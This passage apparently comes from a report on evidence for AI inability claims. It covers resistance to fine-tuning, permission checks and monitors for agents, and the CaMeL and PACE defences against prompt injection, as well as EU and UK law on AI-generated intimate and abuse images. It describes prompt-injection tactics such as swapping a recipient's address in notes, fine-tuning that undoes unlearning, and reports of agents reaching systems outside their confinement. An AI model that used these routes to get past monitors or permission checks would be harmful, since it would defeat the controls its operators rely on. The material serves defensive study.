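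The first test of sealing used facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. It recorded the highest forbidden score at any point in the attack where the model kept at least 90 percent of its general performance. Protection varied greatly with the model. Sealing cut this score from 50.1 to 27.9 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 98.5 to 98.4 percent for Qwen3.5-9B when the attacker's facts differed from the developer's.

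The second test used Zephyr-7B, which already had hazardous knowledge. After 125 updates on biology papers, the sealed model scored 34.1 percent on the WMDP questions, compared with 65.4 percent for the unprotected model. But a version protected with RMU scored 34.8 percent under the same attack, and Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's effect on the same model with only ten unrelated examples. The attack was therefore probably far weaker than what a competent attacker could do, and the low score is little evidence that sealing would withstand a stronger one.

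## Preventing actions through permissions and isolation

Unlearning and data filtering are meant to keep certain knowledge or abilities out of a model. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit what other software will do for it. This works better for actions than for text, because a model needs other software to send an email or delete a file, while harmful text can do damage as soon as somebody reads it.

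An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as "send an email" with a recipient and a message, and the tool, which is ordinary software, carries it out. If that requires a file or a network connection, the tool has to request it from the operating system through a system call. Both the tool and the operating system can deny the requests they receive.

Suppose a company lets an agent read its inbox and send mail, but only to addresses at the company's domain. Whenever the agent tries to send an email, a short program checks the recipient's domain and blocks the email if it differs from the company's. Under plain sampling, the model always has some chance of generating a request to email an outside address, but the program blocks the request however likely it was. The developer can therefore set the tolerated probability of sending mail outside the domain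 at zero for every prompt and every model that has to use this tool, even a model trained to cause harm.

### The monitor theorem

Amer and colleagues, whose theorem on guards ties perfect filtering to decidable policies, prove a matching result for monitors. A monitor watches a program as it runs and can stop it before any action. Let $s$ be the sequence of actions so far and $a$ the action that the program is about to take. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences, called Bad. The empty sequence is never in Bad, and once a sequence is forbidden, so is everything that continues it. An exact monitor stops the program whenever adding $a$ to $s$ would produce a forbidden sequence, and at no other time. The theorem is

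$$\text{an exact monitor exists} \iff \text{Bad is decidable.}$$

The proof follows the one for guards, except that we classify a sequence by feeding its actions to an exact monitor one at a time and checking whether the monitor stops any of them. As with guards, if Bad is undecidable, every monitor that stops all forbidden sequences also stops infinitely many permitted ones.

By definition, a monitor observes every action and can stop each one, so exact enforcement requires both of these abilities and a decidable policy.

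A monitor has a large advantage over a guard that reads a program in advance, because it only has to detect an email to an outsider when the program is about to send it. No guard can determine for every program whether it will ever send such an email.

### Where the email agent meets the conditions

The company's rule is decidable, since checking it only requires comparing two pieces of text. A rule about sequences can be decidable too, such as "no outside mail after the agent has opened the payroll file". The monitor then has to keep a record of what the agent has opened.

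A rule against sending confidential information is different, because whether a message breaks it depends on what the message means. Amer and colleagues show that no exact monitor exists if the forbidden act is delivering a string from an undecidable set, so in that case monitoring has the same limit as filtering.

A check on an agent's mail tool can miss messages that the agent sends through other tools. If its calendar tool emails invitations to outside guests, for example, those messages leave the company without passing the check. To intercept a message, the check must also run before the message is sent. A program that reads the log of sent mail every evening observes every message but cannot stop any of them.

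Even if the company meets all three conditions, the agent can still do harm through permitted actions. It could email the wrong bank details to the accounts department, and an employee might then pay a stranger. The monitor would correctly allow this email because it stays inside the company. Amer and colleagues point out that when a later action causes the harm, a monitor on that action may be able to stop it. Here, the payment system could refuse transfers to unapproved accounts.

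### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Many email agents need to write to customers, so their owners cannot ban all outside addresses. This leaves the agents open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Permission to send an email therefore has to depend on where the address came from.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which enforces this kind of rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Willison discusses this example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

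A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program:

1. Find the meeting notes.
2. Extract Bob's address from them.
3. Extract the name of the document.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to the address.

A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, does the extraction in steps 2 and 3. The privileged model never receives the notes, so an instruction hidden in them cannot add a sixth step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch.

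Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in it. Someone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the system will then send them the document even though the plan hasn't changed.

CaMeL closes this gap by running the plan in its own interpreter, which labels every value. The labels record a value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The address comes from the notes, so it counts as untrusted if the notes do. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their labels. An email policy might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the document. If the address fails the check, CaMeL can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it.

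### Results and cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and plants malicious instructions in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. One replaced a document that the user had told the agent to obey. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which triggered the benchmark's text-matching rule.

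*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67 percent of tasks, although their reference for the figure points to a different paper. Later reruns found a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

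Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs with each of two models. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks and let some attacks through.

The guarantee itself causes some of the lost tasks. If a user asks an agent to read a bill and pay it, the account number has to come from the bill, which is untrusted. A strict policy therefore forbids the payment even if nobody has tampered with the bill. Asking the user to approve each exception would let the agent finish the task, but Willison warns that people who see too many requests start approving all of them. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies.

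CaMeL also uses more computation. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task attempt, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Of 13,935 attacks in those tests, 20 succeeded.

These attack counts can mislead because many attacks never reach the policies. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that would not normally appear in a plan for the task. Those pairs test the separation of instructions from data, and only the other 47 test data tracking much.

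### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller note that it also doesn't check the agent's final reply to the user. A summary could repeat a malicious instruction from a document, and the user might carry it out. Secrets can also leak indirectly, such as through how long a plan takes to run or how often it repeats a step.

Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. If an attacker has replaced the document, the agent carries out the attacker's instructions by doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of all defences that track where data came from.

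CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues found that a secret can determine the value of a variable that CaMeL still labels public. They built an alternative, LLMbda, and used a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) to prove that LLMbda's labels limit how data can influence the result. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. It also lets a plan explicitly declare untrusted data trustworthy, which weakens the protection against tampering. In 1,296 attacked runs, two attacks succeeded, both by replacing a document that told the agent what to pay.

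The guarantee may also fail when CaMeL becomes part of a larger system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group, because data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as a trusted instruction. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 0.2 percent for separately protected agents and 12.9 percent for undefended ones.

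Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and keeps up to 57 percent of frontier models' performance. The plan still cannot gain new steps, but misleading content on the screen can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Policies are also harder to apply to a click than to a request to email a named person, because a click at certain coordinates might log in or delete a file, depending on what is there.

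CaMeL also applies its policies to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this rule, because stopping the agent leaves the ticket open. Nikolaou and colleagues' method checks the whole plan before it runs and sends it back to the model if any path would break the rule. It rejects some safe plans because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

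### PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed *PACE*. It lets the model read untrusted text while planning, then checks each tool call just before it runs. One check follows recorded paths from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe action and looks for a place to cut them. The other compares the action's effects with what the user authorised. If the user asked for one email to Bob at a stated address, an email to anyone else fails the second check, whatever led the model to request it.

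Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL on AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks and the share of tasks completed, both in percent.

| Model | No defence: attacks, tasks | CaMeL: attacks, tasks | PACE: attacks, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0, 62.6 | 0.3, 35.1 | 0.0, 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8, 75.7 | 28.1, 60.0 | 5.1, 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0, 73.8 | 36.1, 57.0 | 8.1, 72.1 |

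PACE did better on both measures with all three models. But attacks on CaMeL succeeded far more often with the last two models than in the other reruns, where few or none did. The reruns may have used different CaMeL setups or different ways of counting success, so the comparison is weak evidence about how CaMeL performs at its best.

The proofs also don't cover the version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a version called PACE-C cuts every recorded path from protected data to an unsafe action. All the experiments used PACE-P, which can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it. Restoring the call can reopen the path that the first check cut.

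An experiment with parts of PACE-P switched off shows the reason for this compromise. On a smaller set of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks completed from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The authority check alone also stopped every attack, and 64.6 percent of tasks were still completed, compared with 67.2 percent under the full PACE-P. The authority check, which compares actions with the user's request, therefore provided most of the useful protection in this test.

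On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, CaMeL completed no tasks with two of the three models and 3.75 percent with the third. Its low attack rates there are weak evidence of security, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. PACE-P completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on the full benchmark, but only half as many in the smaller experiment.

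Li and colleagues also searched for new attacks that adapt to the defence. None succeeded in 30 test cases, compared with 21 against an undefended agent. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Even PACE-C's guarantee covers only the data paths and effects that its records represent. It doesn't cover a secret that the model has paraphrased or a tool's undeclared effects.

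### Three claims about the same agent

A developer who says that the company's agent "cannot email outsiders" might be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A change that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot request outside mail | Failure to write a valid request despite strong elicitation and fine-tuning | Better prompts, tools or training |
| The system does not permit outside mail | A decidable rule, and a proof or code review showing that every route to sending mail passes the check | A new tool or an error in the check |
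| The system as installed prevents outside mail | Inspection and tests of the running system, including its accounts, settings and network connections | A changed setting or an overlooked connection |

The claim about the model is almost certainly false, since any model that can email a colleague can write another address in the same field. The company doesn't need the claim to be true, because the permission check works whatever the model requests.

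Tests of a permission check should therefore not depend on whether the model misbehaves. If an agent ignores a malicious email, it never attempts the forbidden call, so the check isn't tested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead sends the forbidden call directly to the enforcement software, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The company could do the same by submitting requests to message outside addresses through every tool that can send messages.

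Such tests on a developer's own machine support only the claim about the design, because the installed copy may have an extra account or an old version of the policy. This difference matters even more for isolation, where the operator tries to remove every route to the outside instead of checking each request. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that agents they had believed to be confined had reached outside systems, Anthropic in a disclosure on 30 July and OpenAI in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic's cases occurred in misconfigured evaluations, so the intended design was no evidence of what the installed system would prevent.

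An operator who claims isolation should therefore inspect and test the actual installation, and do so again after every change to its tools, accounts or network. People or models skilled at cyberattacks should try to break the isolation as part of these tests, because a capable agent may find a route that nobody listed. Amer and colleagues also want an assurance to include its assumptions about observation and interception, and to distinguish proved properties from measured reliability. For the email agent, the company could cite a proof that the check refuses every outside address, but it would need evidence from its own network that no message can bypass the check.

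## Legal bans on AI systems that generate intimate or child abuse images

A developer can word its own inability claim to fit the evidence, but it has to meet a legal ban as the legislature worded it. European Union law has prohibited non-consensual AI-generated sexual images of real people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban does not cover every system able to produce such images, although some news outlets reported that it does.

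### What the European Union prohibits

The bans mainly target "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Euronews (2026) put worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the European Commission's original November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in 2026.

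The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. A company may not put a system that generates such material on the market if either of these conditions holds:

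- Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A nudification app breaks the rule because of its purpose. A general image generator breaks it only if it can produce the material and its safeguards are inadequate. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, add that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability.

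*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority as saying of the ban, "This is not a strict prohibition." However, *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* (Politis) reported that the EU would ban systems "capable of" generating nude images of real people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) was closer to the text, describing a ban on systems without adequate technical safeguards.

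Under a separate rule, deployers (the organisations that use a system) break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental generation does not count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons, so the authorities would generally have to rely on criminal law against them.

The recitals list measures a company could take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system will produce the material. Neither the articles on the ban nor these recitals set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If users sent three million requests for prohibited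 images and a filter missed one in 100,000, the system would still produce 30 images.

### Deciding whether an image is prohibited

During negotiations over which images to ban, Dalmacija Danas reported in *Europska unija raspravlja o zabrani AI pornografije* that a Commission draft listed the body parts that would count as intimate but left open whether to include breasts. The final text counts exposed female breasts as intimate. It excludes cartoonish pictures and pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted by Soares, objects that some Muslim women would experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, though it isn't sexually explicit.

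Even with an agreed list of body parts, no program can decide whether a picture is prohibited from the picture alone. Two identical nudes of adults may differ only in whether the person consented, and a realistic face may belong to a real person or to nobody. An output filter therefore has to block some lawful pictures or let through some prohibited ones. Under the recitals, a company whose system is intended to make intimate images of real people is expected to collect proof of consent. The oracle then relies partly on a record about the person in the picture, rather than on the picture alone.

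### Two possible rules applied to three systems

A law could instead ban every system that can produce the images. The table compares such a rule with the one the EU adopted.

| System | Ban on any system able to produce the images | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Banned | Banned because of its purpose |
| General image model on the company's servers, with a filter | Banned if anyone can get one such image past the filter | Allowed if the safeguards are adequate and the company corrects failures |
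| Open-weight image model with a removable filter | Banned if the model can produce the images without the filter | Depends on how much work removal takes and which safeguards remain |

Under the stricter rule, the company with the hosted model could never show that it complies, because nobody can prove that a filter for realistic images catches everything. The company would have to remove the ability from the model or leave the market. The EU rule requires something a company can document, but a filter that satisfies a regulator this year may stop doing so once a way around it becomes widely known, and the company then has to correct the fault.

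The ban's application to open-weight models is less clear. If the filter is a separate program, a user may be able to switch it off by changing a few lines of code. The ban covers outcomes that need no "significant technical modification", but the regulation doesn't define this phrase. Deleting a filter is probably not significant, while retraining the model on a large new set of images probably is. On that reading, a removable filter would do little to help the developer comply, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards in the model's parameters.

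The recitals say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source. One such measure could be to publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which needs further components such as a user interface, so a developer who publishes only parameters might argue that the ban doesn't apply. Anyone who turns those parameters into a nudification app and puts it on the EU market would still break the rule on intended purpose.

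### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

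On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Such a request can lead to an investigation but is not a finding that anyone broke the law, as tv3.lt notes in *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

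The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News article, relays this finding from Politico and adds that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act, while eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. These websites are the easiest cases under the rule because their purpose is plain, so their continued availability reflects slow enforcement more than unclear wording.

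### Grok

Much of the pressure for the EU ban came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, Grok gained the ability to edit pictures, and users filled the social network X with sexualised fakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026). Dalmacija Danas cites an estimate of about three million such images in 11 days, including sexualised pictures as well as nudes, with tens of thousands involving minors. One widely reported fake showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, and the EU ban would usually not cover a picture like that.

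In January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and had limited image generation through that account to paying users. But Politico found that the measures did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), so at best they blocked these edits through one way of reaching the model.

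Outside tests did not confirm a fix. After the announcement, Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and of colleagues who had agreed to take part. Grok produced sexualised pictures for most of their requests, even when they told it that the person did not consent. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that the Dutch newspaper AD tested a newer version in February and concluded that it "seems to have removed any kind of restraint". The example it gives is a fake video of the Dutch parliament making Nazi salutes, which suggests weak safeguards in general but is little evidence about intimate images.

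Regulators quickly opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law. In February, 61 data protection authorities from around the world issued a joint statement calling for robust safeguards and reminding all organisations that develop or use such systems of the law. They did not rule on Grok in the statement. Regulators cannot impose fines under the new ban for the January pictures, because it did not yet apply then.

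### Testing a model without committing a crime

The Reuters test was possible because adults can consent to fake pictures of themselves. Their consent means the picture is not prohibited, but the test still shows whether the system would make similar pictures of other people. No such test exists for child sexual abuse material, because a child cannot consent and in many countries generating the material is a crime whatever the motive. A developer who claims that a model cannot produce it may therefore never have checked directly.

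The EU regulation makes an exception for child abuse material where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people with a lawful reason to handle such material. According to the recitals, this includes legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. But a recital cannot create this defence in a country whose law lacks it, and under the recitals the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws. A tester who works in several countries would need to check the law in each.

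In England and Wales, it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception for authorised testers in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate these images. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

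The government said that a group of experts would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing. A tester has protection only once the power is in force and ministers have authorised that tester, and only for work within the terms of the authorisation. The same bill contained a new offence for AI tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images. Like the first condition of the EU rule, that offence depends on what a tool is for, so it does not criminalise every general model that could be misused.

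Testers without authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence. They can send text to a prompt filter and stop before the model generates anything, but this tests only the filter. They can also check whether the model produces sexual images of adults. If it never does, even after strong elicitation, it probably cannot produce sexual images of children either. The test is inconclusive if the model does produce sexual images of adults.

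### Prevention before and after training

Because direct tests are so restricted, evidence about the training data matters more here than for most other inability claims. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected entries of child abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of links to about five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, which produced the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Much of the work of checking datasets relies on matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at them. Matching cannot find images that no authority has catalogued, so developers also need classifiers, which make mistakes.

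Even a perfect search that found no abuse images in a model's training data would not show that the model cannot produce them. Image models learn objects, styles and settings from different pictures and can combine them, so a model can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen one. For the same reason, a model that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and lawful adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images. Filtering biology papers out of a language model's training data is more effective at removing an ability, because missing facts are harder to assemble from the remaining data.

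A developer who wants a model to lack this ability therefore has to keep lawful adult sexual content and lawful images of children apart in the training data, usually by removing sexual content altogether. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, recommended such a separation in 2024. Removing sexual content makes the model worse at generating lawful adult nudity, including some art and medical images. It also allows much better evidence of inability, because testers can legally check whether a model produces adult sexual images. For an open-weight model, the claim of inability still has to include a limit on retraining.

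Filters on prompts and finished images can catch combinations that data cleaning leaves possible. On a hosted service, the company can also update the filters when somebody gets past them, suspend accounts and report abuse. The EU recitals include all of these among possible measures. Filters have the same limits for images as for text, so for an open-weight model, the developer's choice of training data may be the only safeguard that takes real effort to undo.
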